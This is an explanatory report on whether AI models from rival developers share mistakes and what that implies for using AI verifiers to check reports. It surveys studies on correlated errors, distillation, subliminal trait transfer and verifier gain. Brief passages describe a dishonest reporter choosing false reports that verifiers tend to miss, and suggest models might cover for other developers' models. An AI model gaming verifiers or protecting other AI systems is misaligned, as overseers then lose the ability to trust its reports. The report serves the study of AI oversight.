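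Using different coding tools did little to stop programs from failing on the same inputs. Among pairs of programs that each failed at least once, 65% of same-tool pairs failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of pairs from different tools. These percentages exclude programs that never failed, including all 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex. In this experiment, choosing the right tool would have helped more than voting among programs.

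*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems. A majority vote among three programs achieved 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed when the programs came from more than one model, and 27% when they came from the same model. Using five programs instead of three didn't raise either figure. Different models therefore helped more than repeated attempts by one model, but no combination beat the best single model. Among programs that passed a basic screening, 98% of those from OpenAI's GPT-OSS were fully correct, compared with 97% for the most reliable pairing, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini.

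Failures that look different can also have the same cause. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 distinct patterns, but Nogueira and colleagues read the code and found that most of the programs relied on the same kind of shortcut. The twelve models did not include the largest frontier systems, and the stronger models' failures overlapped less with the others', so the best current models may share fewer failures. Hard test cases may also explain some of the overlap, and researchers disagree about how far difficulty accounts for AI models making the same mistakes.

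### From programs to AI verifiers

Eckhardt and Lee's argument applies to AI verifiers almost unchanged. θ(x) becomes the chance that a randomly chosen verifier passes the false report x. If some false reports are harder to catch than others, two verifiers will miss the same ones more often than they would if their errors were independent, even if their developers share no data or methods. So it is never safe to calculate the chance that both miss a false report by multiplying their miss rates just because they come from different companies.

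The alternative is to measure how often both verifiers miss the same false report, which takes many test cases if the rate is low. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that it takes about 4,600 tests without a failure to be 99% confident that a safety system fails less than once in 1,000 demands, and about 46,000 for less than once in 10,000. The owners of the pump company would need a similar number of realistic false reports, and would have to repeat the tests whenever a developer replaced its model.

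The experiments with AI-written code are less direct evidence about verifiers, because writing a program is a different task from judging one. A model might make the geometry mistake in its own program and still notice it in a program it didn't write.

Knight and Leveson tested the launch programs on random inputs, but a dishonest reporter can choose what to submit to verifiers. In the two-input example, two method A programs fail together 1.64% of the time on average, but 3.24% of the time if someone sends only the second input. A reporter that learns which false reports tend to get through could likewise raise the joint miss rate well above the rate the owners measured on a random sample.

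Littlewood and Miller's result gives the owners a reason to combine a verifier with a surveyor. The verifier is good at catching ledger errors but poor at catching invented stock, and the surveyor has the opposite strengths, so the covariance between their misses could well be negative. The owners would still have to check this. Littlewood and colleagues warn that even safety systems that measure different physical quantities may share design faults.

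## Do models from rival developers make the same mistakes?

AI models from rival developers make many of the same mistakes. Researchers measure the overlap by giving the models the same questions, marking the answers against a key and comparing the errors, much as Knight and Leveson compared the failures of their students' programs. Researchers agree the overlap is large but disagree about whether it shows that the models are alike or only that some questions are hard for all of them.

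### How often models choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often each pair of models chose the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. The data came from two public leaderboards. One, from the AI company Hugging Face, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions. The other, Stanford's HELM, covered 71 models and 14,042 questions.

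When both models in a pair got a HELM question wrong, the average pair chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question has three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the average pair matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

A verifier that checks a report by working out the answer itself will miss an error if it makes the same one. Suppose the pump company's agents and the verifier both get a figure wrong. If their figures differ, the verifier objects and the owners know to look into it, but if the figures match, the verifier approves the report. Kim and colleagues saw this effect when they used one model's answers to grade the other models. The grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it marked their wrong answers as right whenever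 it had made the same mistake.

Random choice is a low baseline, though. Question writers try to make wrong options tempting, so two people who both got a question wrong would probably also pick the same wrong answer more than a third of the time.

More accurate models chose the same wrong answer more often. In the regression for HELM, two models of average accuracy from different companies did so about 60% of the time, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average did so about 74% of the time. The rise on Hugging Face was smaller, from about 40% to 45%.

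Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared the results with their own ratings of 450 résumé–job pairs. The errors of models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. This figure is probably too high, because each model's error is its rating minus the same human rating, so any mistake in the human rating appears in both models' errors.

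A more recent test also found that models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions, without internet access. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%.

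A majority vote of the 15 models beat 11 of them, so voting would have helped someone who didn't know which model was best. Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting does not help therefore depends on what the vote is compared with. The gain was still much smaller than it would have been if the models' errors were independent. The average model was right on about 75% of questions, and 15 independent models with that average accuracy would reach about 98% by majority vote.

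Only five of the 305 questions were missed by all 15 models, and some of those were poor tests of legal knowledge. One asked about a resolution that the models had not received, and another was ambiguous. On the other 300 questions (98.4%), at least one model was right, but the votes alone didn't show which one.

### Chance-adjusted agreement

Accurate models agree a lot simply because they are both usually right. Two independent models that are each right 95% of the time will agree on at least 90% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a measure called CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement) that corrects for this:

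CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option, averaged over all questions. It uses the probabilities that each model assigns to the options, so two models that both narrowly prefer option A count as less alike than two that are both certain of it. If every question has n options, chance agreement is

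p₁·p₂ + (1−p₁)(1−p₂) / (n−1)

where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the models assign to the right option. The first term covers both models being right. The second covers both being wrong and happening to choose the same wrong option.

CAPA is 0 if two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 if they always give the same answer with complete certainty. For example, two independent models that are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions would agree on about 65.3% of them by chance. If two models with that accuracy actually agree on 80%, their CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42.

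For two verifiers that answer only "true" or "false" and have the same overall error rate, CAPA equals the ordinary correlation between their errors. With more possible answers, the two measures differ, so a CAPA score from a multiple-choice test can't be used directly in the joint miss formula.

Goel and colleagues found that CAPA rises with capability, which fits Kim and colleagues' result on accuracy. Both studies are from the first half of 2025 and tested models that are now old. If the trend has continued, today's models make fewer mistakes but have a larger proportion of them in common.

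Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. After adjusting for the accuracy of the graded models, the correlation between similarity and score ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across the nine judges. Using a verifier from another developer therefore doesn't fully remove models' bias toward their own family, because a rival's model may also make similar mistakes.

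### Panels of judges

Judging an answer is a different task from giving one, so studies of judges are closer to the owners' situation. Kohli's nine judges, which were together worth 2.18 independent votes, labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common label as correct.

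The nine judges were unanimous on 319 pairs, and 29 of those verdicts (9.1%) were wrong. If their errors had been independent, only about 0.02% of unanimous verdicts would have been wrong. Including pairs where they gave different wrong labels, all nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

Panels of people had more effective votes than the models, 4.0 to 5.8 across three datasets against 2.2 to 2.5. But this comparison favours people, because the answer most people gave is treated as correct. When most people make the same mistake, it counts as correct and a model that avoids it is marked wrong. Kohli also simulated the human panels by drawing ten labels at random for each item, which assumes that people's errors on any given item are independent.

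Unclear labels could also have made the models look more alike than they are, but the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent votes on the 179 of the 1,000 pairs where at least 80% of annotators agreed on the label. They were worth 1.99 on RewardBench, a test in which judges choose the better of two answers and the answer key doesn't come from a vote among annotators. Asking the judges to reason step by step on the sentence pairs raised the correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46.

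A different kind of trained judge might make different mistakes. A decision model returns only a probability for each permitted answer, such as "met" or "not met" for a marking criterion, and writes no text. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three language models, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, on about 5,000 judgments that people had also made, including marks for chemistry answers and essays.

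When the decision model Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent. For the Decider, the other decision model, they did so 86.5% of the time, compared with an expected 48%. These percentages cover only the decision models' most confident errors, which probably include many of the most tempting wrong answers, so the overlap across all errors could be lower. The Decider is also more similar to the language models than it sounds, because Perplexity built it by further training a Qwen language model.

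The human labels are again a weak point. On all seven task sets with graded scales, the judges agreed with each other more than with the labels. Rao and Callison-Burch note that on six of the seven, Jev and all three language models gave lower average ratings than people did. The human raters may have followed conventions that nobody wrote down for the models.

### The 67-model study

One frequently cited result turned out to be wrong. TeckNexus' *Model Redundancy Doesn’t Mean Safety* presents a study of 67 frontier models as TeckNexus's own research and warns that the models "increasingly fail together". The study is almost certainly *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which tested 67 models from 21 providers and measured how often they all got the same question wrong.

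In the first version of that paper, all 67 models failed on 17 of 330 maths questions, or 5.2%. The correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. This gap widened as the researchers added more models, which may be where TeckNexus got the word "increasingly". The widening is an effect of the number of models compared and doesn't show that models are becoming more alike over time.

In September 2026 the study's website, *CO · FAILURE* (2026), published a correction. An audit had traced all 17 shared failures to errors in the evaluation. In 16 cases the grading was at fault. For example, one answer in the key was "864 inches²", which no response could match. The other case involved a truncated answer. The corrected number of maths questions that every model got wrong is 0 out of 330.

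Other results from the study changed too. The first version reported that every model failed on 10 of 79 science questions without seeing the answer options. Most of those ten questions made no sense without the options, and at least one model correctly answered each of 54 questions that did. After the audit, the only question in any of the tests that every model got wrong was one of 124 on a general knowledge benchmark, and reviewers considered it ambiguous.

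The corrected result is somewhat reassuring for the owners, but zero failures in 330 questions is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 1%. And if the owners rejected every report that any of 67 verifiers objected to, they would also reject many true reports. The correction doesn't affect the paper's mathematical argument that, as in the example of panels X and Y, the correlations between pairs can't determine how often a whole panel fails.

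A faulty answer key makes models look more alike than they are, because every model that gives the right answer appears to make the same mistake. Such faults are common. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* reports that up to 5% of questions in GSM8K, a popular test of school maths, are flawed. After researchers revised the test, DeepSeek-R1 moved from third-lowest to second place.

Faulty answer keys could also exaggerate how much shared errors increase with capability. Suppose 2% of the answers in a key are wrong. Most of the recorded errors would be real for a model that fails 30% of the questions, but for a model that fails 3%, most could be errors in the key, and another model of that quality would share nearly all of them. Neither the 60% figure for HELM nor the rise in CAPA rules this out.

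### Are some questions just hard for every model?

Even with a perfect answer key, models could fail on the same questions because some questions are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee showed that differences in difficulty alone make separately written programs fail together. Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, argues that difficulty explains most of the overlap in AI models' failures.

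Zinner began with 395 models and 27,842 questions. Only about 4% of the possible pairs of models had answered enough of the same questions to compare, and for those the median CAPA was 0.498. Zinner then fitted an *item response model*, a method that psychologists developed for scoring exams:

P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(s−b)))

Here s is the model's skill, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The method estimates all three from the pattern of right and wrong answers. It then subtracts the predicted probability of a right answer from each actual result (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and checks whether the remainders still correlate between models. The median correlation was −0.018, or practically zero.

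The drop from 0.498 to −0.018 is not a strict comparison, because CAPA and the correlation of remainders are different measures. Zinner also had ten models all answer the same 1,500 new questions. A small positive correlation of 0.068 remained between models from different families.

Kohli found nearly the opposite. The nine judges reached 72% accuracy by majority vote, 22 percentage points below what independent judges with the same error rates would have reached. Shared difficulty accounted for only 6.8% of this shortfall. Dividing the sentence pairs into ten levels of difficulty instead of three raised the share to 13.5%. On other datasets the share was higher, but never more than about a third.

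The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Kohli and Zinner define difficulty differently. Kohli counts an item as hard if people disagree about it, while Zinner counts it as hard if models get it wrong. Suppose every model approves the outdated tax rate in the pump company's accounts. Accountants who have read the new rules would easily spot the mistake and agree about it, so Kohli would count the item as easy, and difficulty couldn't explain why the models share the error. Zinner would count the same item as very hard because every model got it wrong, which leaves no shared error unexplained.

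Kohli's method probably understates the role of difficulty, because its three or ten difficulty levels are coarse and some items may be hard for any AI system but easy for people. Zinner's method can overstate it, because it counts anything that makes all the models err as part of the question's difficulty.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) examined this problem using the same leaderboards as Kim and colleagues, whose study Nikhil Garg also worked on. When the analysis accounted for difficulty, most of the correlation between models disappeared, and some correlations turned slightly negative. The paper estimated difficulty separately for each answer option, so a wrong option's appeal counted as part of the difficulty. This adjustment therefore removes much of what the 60% figure measures.

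They then showed that the same method can miss real similarity. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their design and training, the models seemed unrelated. The correlation between them appeared only after they added other developers' models to the analysis. The same thing happened with 40 *random forests*, a simpler type of prediction program, which all worked in nearly the same way. If all the models in a sample are alike, there are no differing answers from which the method could detect that a question was easier than it seemed.

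Jo and colleagues also proved that for any pattern of right and wrong answers, some set of hidden question properties would make the models look independent. The answers alone therefore can't settle the dispute. Settling it requires outside information about which questions are hard, such as how well people, or a model trained on very different data, answer them.

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 small open models for quantities that can only be estimated roughly, instead of multiple-choice answers. The models tended to miss in the same direction on the same questions, with a correlation of about 0.65 on measures that limit the influence of extreme quantities. If difficulty had only made the answers noisier, some models would have guessed too high and others too low.

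All the models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, but correcting for this tendency still left the correlation at 0.60 to 0.69. Errors in the answer key were not the main cause either. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of its answers as possibly wrong, and dropping those questions changed the average errors only slightly. They don't claim to know whether the models err in the same direction because of similar training text or because something in the questions is misleading.

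The evidence leaves little doubt that models in general share many mistakes. I think a good part of this overlap probably isn't explained by how hard the tasks are, because Kohli's judges shared so many errors even where people largely agreed. But Kohli tested only nine judges, mostly on one kind of task.

### How much the developer matters

The dispute over difficulty does not change how many false reports get past the owners' verifiers. In the item response model, if a false report's difficulty is two units above each verifier's skill and the discrimination parameter a is 1, each verifier misses the report 88% of the time. Both miss it 78% of the time, even though their errors are uncorrelated after accounting for difficulty and skill.

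What the owners should do depends on why the verifiers fail. If a report is hard for any model, a verifier from another developer will struggle just as much as a second one from the same developer. The owners would do better to use a more capable verifier or supply evidence that makes the report easier to check. If the verifiers fail because of something in their training, a model with different training could catch what they miss, but switching developers would help only if the new developer's training differed in the relevant way.

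Several of the studies checked directly whether models from the same developer are more alike:

| Study | Measure | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kim and colleagues, Hugging Face | Same wrong answer when both err | 6.6 points higher within a company |
| Kim and colleagues, HELM | Same wrong answer when both err | 2.2 points higher within a company |
| Kohli, sentence pairs | Correlation of errors | About 0.05 higher within a family |
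| Kohli, RewardBench | Correlation of errors | About 0.11 higher within a family |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Correlation of estimation errors | No clear difference |
| Zinner, older results | Match between groups of models that fail together and developers (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.01 |
| Zinner, new questions | Same | −0.07 |

Sharing a developer makes some difference in most of these results, but the difference is small compared with the overlap between all models. The Hugging Face figure understates the effect of model family, because sharing a base architecture added another 7.6 points. Kohli's estimate for the sentence pairs rests on only two same-family pairs of models, one from OpenAI and one from Meta.

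Some of the closest matches were between models from rival developers. Kohli's three most correlated pairs all combined models from different developers, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the panel's effective votes fell from 2.18 to 1.93. In the Colombian test, Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Manrique and colleagues found that models grouped more by ability than by developer.

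Models from different companies can also closely resemble each other. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed. The researchers knew of no public statement that the two models were related.

Using a second developer's model can still help. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the average error by 6.6% compared with using several copies of each one, although no mixture beat the most accurate model. But most of the evidence comes from short questions with fixed answers, and the owners need to know about long reports in which somebody may have invented the stock.

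## Why would competing developers' models fail alike?

Models from competing developers could share mistakes because they learn from the same text or from each other's outputs, because they go through similar training, or because their developers face the same market pressures. These causes need different remedies.

### Shared web text and data suppliers

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large amount of text, much of it from the public web. Developers collect this text separately but gather many of the same pages, so all their models can learn the same popular misconception.

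*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) compared four model families' output on the world's writing systems and found that they overstated and understated the same features. The paper attributes this to shared web text. That is plausible, but all four families learned from the web, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the text from that of other things they share.

Models' errors also overlap in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about events and found that the errors of each pair had a correlation of 0.74 to 0.82. It suggests shared training text, similar feedback training and similar architecture as possible causes. But part of the correlation is automatic, because the models' errors on each question are measured against the same outcome. Two models that answered 50% to every question would have perfectly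 correlated errors.

Word frequency alone doesn't explain why models agree. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 prompts with many valid answers, such as "Name a tree". Oak made up 95% of the answers about trees, and "serendipity" made up 46% of the answers when the prompt asked for any word at all. The models' favourite was also the answer most common in text in only 14 of the 96 categories. If models had picked answers in proportion to how often the words appear in text, the favourite would have made up about 12% of answers on average, but it made up 63%. Favourites such as "oak" are valid answers, so the results show shared preferences rather than shared mistakes.

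Developers also buy training data, often from the same suppliers. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) reports that the US company Mercor pays lawyers, doctors and other specialists to rate models' answers, and that its main customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Lawfare cites reporting that the top six Chinese labs spend over $500 million a year with US data companies. Developers that share a supplier may still receive different data, because these companies customize much of what they sell.

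If shared training text is the main reason the models fail alike, the most useful second verifier would be one trained on material the first one lacked, such as an accounting firm's private files.

### Training on other models' outputs

Developers sometimes train a model on text that another model wrote, a practice called *distillation*. The new model can pick up the other's mistakes along with its skills. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting Claude's outputs on an "industrial scale" to improve their own models.

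In *When Agents Look the Same*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of copying in how models use software tools. To cancel a flight, every model has to call the cancellation tool, but only some look up the booking first. In thinking mode, Moonshot's Kimi-K2 matched Claude Sonnet 4.5's optional choices 82.6% of the time. That was slightly more often than Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1 (81.0%) and much more often than GPT-5 (71.3%). Without thinking mode, Kimi-K2 matched Sonnet's choices only 70.2% of the time.

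Similar habits don't prove copying, but Yang and colleagues also ran a controlled distillation experiment, in which the student model's tool use became more like its teacher's and less like another model's.

If copying is the main cause, buyers should look for verifiers with different teachers, though that may not be enough because the teachers can resemble each other. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that leading models often give very similar answers to open-ended questions, and warned that learning from several of them doesn't guarantee variety.

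A student model can even inherit traits that don't appear in its training text. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025, according to Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. For example, Cloud's team told a teacher model to love cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They then trained a student on the numbers alone, and it sometimes named cats as its favourite animal.

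*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Cloud's experiments, a teacher model passed a trait to a student only if the two shared a base model or behaved very similarly. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested Qwen and OLMo as each other's teachers and found no transfer in either direction. OLMo students of a Qwen teacher that preferred cats chose cats 1.7% of the time, compared with 1.5% before training.

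This suggests that rivals' models are largely protected from this route. A hidden trait in the pump company's agents could spread to later models in their family without reaching a verifier built on a different base. But models from different companies can share a base. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk reports that the US legal AI company Harvey built its Tenet model on Moonshot's Kimi K3.

The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they retrained all of the student's weights instead of a small add-on, and that it usually weakened or vanished when the system prompt changed. But a model may keep a trait that no longer shows in its answers. Vo and colleagues passed a preference for owls through ten generations of students. Without the usual system prompt, the last students never mentioned owls, but their internal activations still showed traces of the preference.

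Ordinary text can carry hidden traits between model families. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) started with a dataset of preferred and rejected answers that contained no Spanish. They kept the examples where an instruction to reply in Spanish most increased a teacher model's preference for the preferred answer over the rejected one. Each example was only weakly related to the instruction, but together they taught a student model to reply in Spanish. Effects of this kind transferred across model families, so if two rival developers trained on the same selected data, their models could acquire the same hidden bias.

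### Similar fine-tuning

After a model has learned from web text, developers fine-tune it on example answers and then on feedback about its own answers. Similar examples, raters and benchmarks could push rival models towards the same judgments. In Parikh's study, training on example answers moved models closer to other models' answers than any other single step did. Lightly tuned models and those tuned to play a persona differed most from the rest.

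Fine-tuning may mostly bring out preferences that a model already has. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, fine-tuned a Llama base model on a small dataset that included one metaphor comparing time to a sandwich. The model did not use that metaphor and called time a river in 48% of its metaphors. The researchers had to repeat an implausible metaphor five to seven times before the model used it. They conclude that more varied fine-tuning data might not eliminate sameness.

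Training data still affects how varied a model's answers are. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared two versions of the open model Olmo 3 that went through the same three training stages with different data, and one gave more varied answers than the other. Both this study and Fortier's measured how much a single model's answers vary, which is only indirect evidence about whether different models make the same mistakes.

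If fine-tuning makes models fail alike, a buyer could look for a verifier fine-tuned with different examples and raters. Parikh's results suggest this would help only somewhat. Much of the difference between the unusual models and the rest disappeared when every model had to give its most probable answer. The unusual models differed from the rest more in the answers they gave occasionally than in their most probable ones.

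### Do models converge on the same picture of the world?

A more ambitious explanation is that good models become alike however they are trained. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) compared models' *representations*, the lists of numbers with which a network encodes an input. The larger the vision and language models were, the more closely they matched in which inputs they represented as similar. The paper proposes that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

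*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) describes two possible reasons. Training may favour simple representations, and fewer representations may work as a model has to handle more tasks. If this is right, using a verifier with a different architecture or different training data would make less and less difference as models improve. This explanation would also fit Kim and colleagues' finding that accurate models share more errors, even across developers.

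Later work has weakened the evidence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that common similarity scores rise with a network's size even when the representations are unrelated. Wide networks produce more chance similarity, and deep networks give researchers more pairs of layers from which to report the best match. Gröger and colleagues measured this chance similarity by shuffling the inputs. After they corrected for it, most of the overall convergence disappeared, but networks still agreed on which inputs were each other's nearest neighbours.

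Models can also encode a problem similarly and then handle it differently. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 16 models on 800 reasoning problems and scored their similarity from 0 to 1. The score averaged 0.875 in the layers before a model's internal state showed whether it would answer correctly, and 0.274 in the layers after that point. Untrained networks with random weights scored 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones, so much of the similarity may come from the architecture. The scores may also be inflated in the way Gröger and colleagues describe.

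Convergence on reality can't by itself explain why models make the same mistakes, because it would lead them to the same correct answers. Convergence could explain shared mistakes if the models are instead converging on the statistics of their training text, including its errors. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a related objection, that the convergence hypothesis risks treating spurious correlations as genuine representation.

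### Market pressure

Developers have good reason to copy what sells and scores well. According to Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), some Chinese data companies sell "sprint packs" to raise developers' benchmark scores. Developers who train for the same tests may neglect the same skills, such as spotting invented stock.

Buyers can add to the problem by choosing the same few models. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed how sensible individual choices can leave everyone worse off. In their model, two firms each hire one person. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

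Suppose three candidates are worth £200,000, £100,000 and nothing. A firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. With one of the standard ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, a firm's average gain is:

| | Other firm makes its own ranking | Other firm uses the algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm makes its own ranking | £124,100 | £122,900 |
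| Firm uses the algorithm | £127,700 | £123,600 |

Each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But if both use it, each gets £123,600, less than the £124,100 each would get if both used their own rankings. The firm that hires second must take the algorithm's second choice, whereas a separate ranking would give it an independent assessment of the remaining candidates.

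The loss here is less than 1%, and it occurs only if the algorithm is just slightly better. If the algorithm put the best candidate first more than about 61% of the time, both firms would gain from using it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) found a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concluded that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk there.

The result doesn't carry over directly to AI verifiers, because two companies can use the same verifier without competing for anything, but the incentives are similar. A bank that lends to fifty companies would benefit if they used different verifiers, since one forgery would then be less likely to fool every verifier. But each company still has reason to buy whichever verifier scores best.

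### What pushes models apart

Developers keep many of their methods secret, which makes the methods harder to copy. They also try to stop rivals from training on their models' outputs. Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information to detect attempts to do this. Preventing it would remove one cause of similarity, but the companies' models would still be trained on some of the same web text.

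Fine-tuning models for different aims can also make their answers differ. In Parikh's test, successive versions of GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen gave increasingly common answers, while Claude's fifth generation reversed that trend.

Competition gives developers a reason to expose each other's failures, as Anthropic's accusation against the three Chinese labs shows. But a developer can only expose mistakes that its staff or models detect. Its models don't necessarily share its rivalries, and might even protect other developers' models.

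### Choosing or training verifiers to differ

A buyer can measure how much models differ without knowing how their developers trained them. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, did this by compressing the models' responses:

distance = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

C(x) and C(y) are the compressed lengths of two responses, and C(xy) is their compressed length when joined. If the responses share many patterns, compressing them together saves space and the distance is small. Tieman and Markou adjusted for the mix of characters in the responses, then tested whether distance on 100 open-ended prompts predicted shared mistakes on ten separate benchmarks.

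Among 38 models, the most similar pairs had a shared-error score of 0.167 and the most different pairs scored 0.086, where 0 is the level expected by chance. Choosing models whose answers differed in meaning barely changed the score (0.141 against 0.139). After controlling for meaning and capability, more distant pairs still tended to share fewer errors. The correlation was modest, at −0.216, but it was negative on all ten benchmarks. The benchmarks didn't ask models to check reports, so the owners would still need to test candidate verifiers on realistic false reports.

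Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* advises organisations to consider where their models come from and to use AI judges with "meaningfully different training lineages", alongside human review and rule-based checks. A regulator could support this by requiring suppliers of verifiers to disclose the base model, any teacher models and the main sources of data. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) also calls on developers to document their training openly.

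None of these studies tried the further step of training verifiers to make different mistakes. Parikh notes that methods exist for training more varied models. But a model that gives varied answers may still make the same mistakes as a rival model, and some unusual answers are wrong. Phi-4, the most unusual model in Parikh's test, gave many answers that no other model gave. Parikh checked 22 of them by hand and found 15 valid. Most of the rest were in the wrong category, such as "barometer" for a type of weather.

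A less accurate verifier can be worth using as a second check if its misses are less correlated with the first verifier's. In the earlier example, verifiers A and B each missed 10% of false reports, with a correlation of 0.4 between their misses. A verifier whose misses had a correlation of only 0.2 with A's could miss up to about 21% of false reports and still be as useful a second check as B. But a developer that markets verifiers by their individual scores would have trouble selling it.

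## Does a verifier from another developer catch more errors?

In several experiments, a verifier from another developer caught errors that the reporter's own model missed. It is less clear how much of the benefit came from the different developer and how much from adding a more capable model.

### Verifier gain

The best case for mixed panels comes from Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* They tested 37 open models on nine benchmarks of maths, logic puzzles and factual knowledge. One model, the solver, answered a question, and a verifier judged whether the answer was right. They then calculated the *verifier gain*:

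verifier gain = verifier's precision − solver's accuracy

Precision is the share of answers passed by the verifier that are right. The gain is how much more accurate the final answers become if the solver keeps trying until the verifier passes one.

Suppose a solver gets 60 out of 100 answers right, and a verifier passes 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. It passes 54 right answers and 8 wrong ones, so its precision (the share of passed answers that are right) is 87%, a gain of 27 percentage points over the solver's 60%. If it passed half of the wrong answers instead, its precision would be 73% and the gain 13 points.

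On average, verification helped most when the solver and verifier came from different model families, less when they came from the same family, and least when a model checked its own answers. More accurate models were more likely to pass wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to pass those from other families. Even between families, verifiers passed more wrong answers when the solver's answers resembled their own.

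A second check by the same model may add little because many models already check their work while answering. Lu and colleagues searched the models' answers for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's. They found such phrases in only 1–2% of answers from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, which gained more from checking themselves.

These results are limited evidence about verifiers from another developer, because some of the cross-family gains came from one developer's models checking each other. Lu and colleagues counted Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as different families, although Alibaba developed both. They also counted a base model and its fine-tuned version as different families.

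The gain also depends on how accurate the solver already is. If the solver in the example got 90 answers right instead of 60, the same verifier would pass 81 right answers and 2 wrong ones, and the gain would fall from 27 points to about 8. A strong model will therefore tend to show a larger gain when it checks answers from weaker families than when it checks its own, even if it is equally good at spotting errors in both. This probably explains part of the difference. It doesn't explain why verifiers passed a larger share of wrong answers from their own family, though a strong model's remaining mistakes may be harder to spot.

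Gains were larger for maths and logic than for factual recall. A finished Sudoku is much quicker to check than to solve, but checking a fact takes the same knowledge as stating it. A verifier is therefore better able to find an arithmetic error in the pump company's ledger than an outdated tax rate.

### Song's 900 reviews

Song's experiment is closer to the owners' situation, because the reviewers had to find errors in longer pieces of work. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. The reviewers were Claude itself, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two of Google's Gemini 2.5 models. Song ran 900 review sessions and compared what different combinations found:

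| Reviews of each piece | Pieces compared | Planted errors found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two by Claude | 30 | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| One by Claude, one by GPT-5.4 | 30 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
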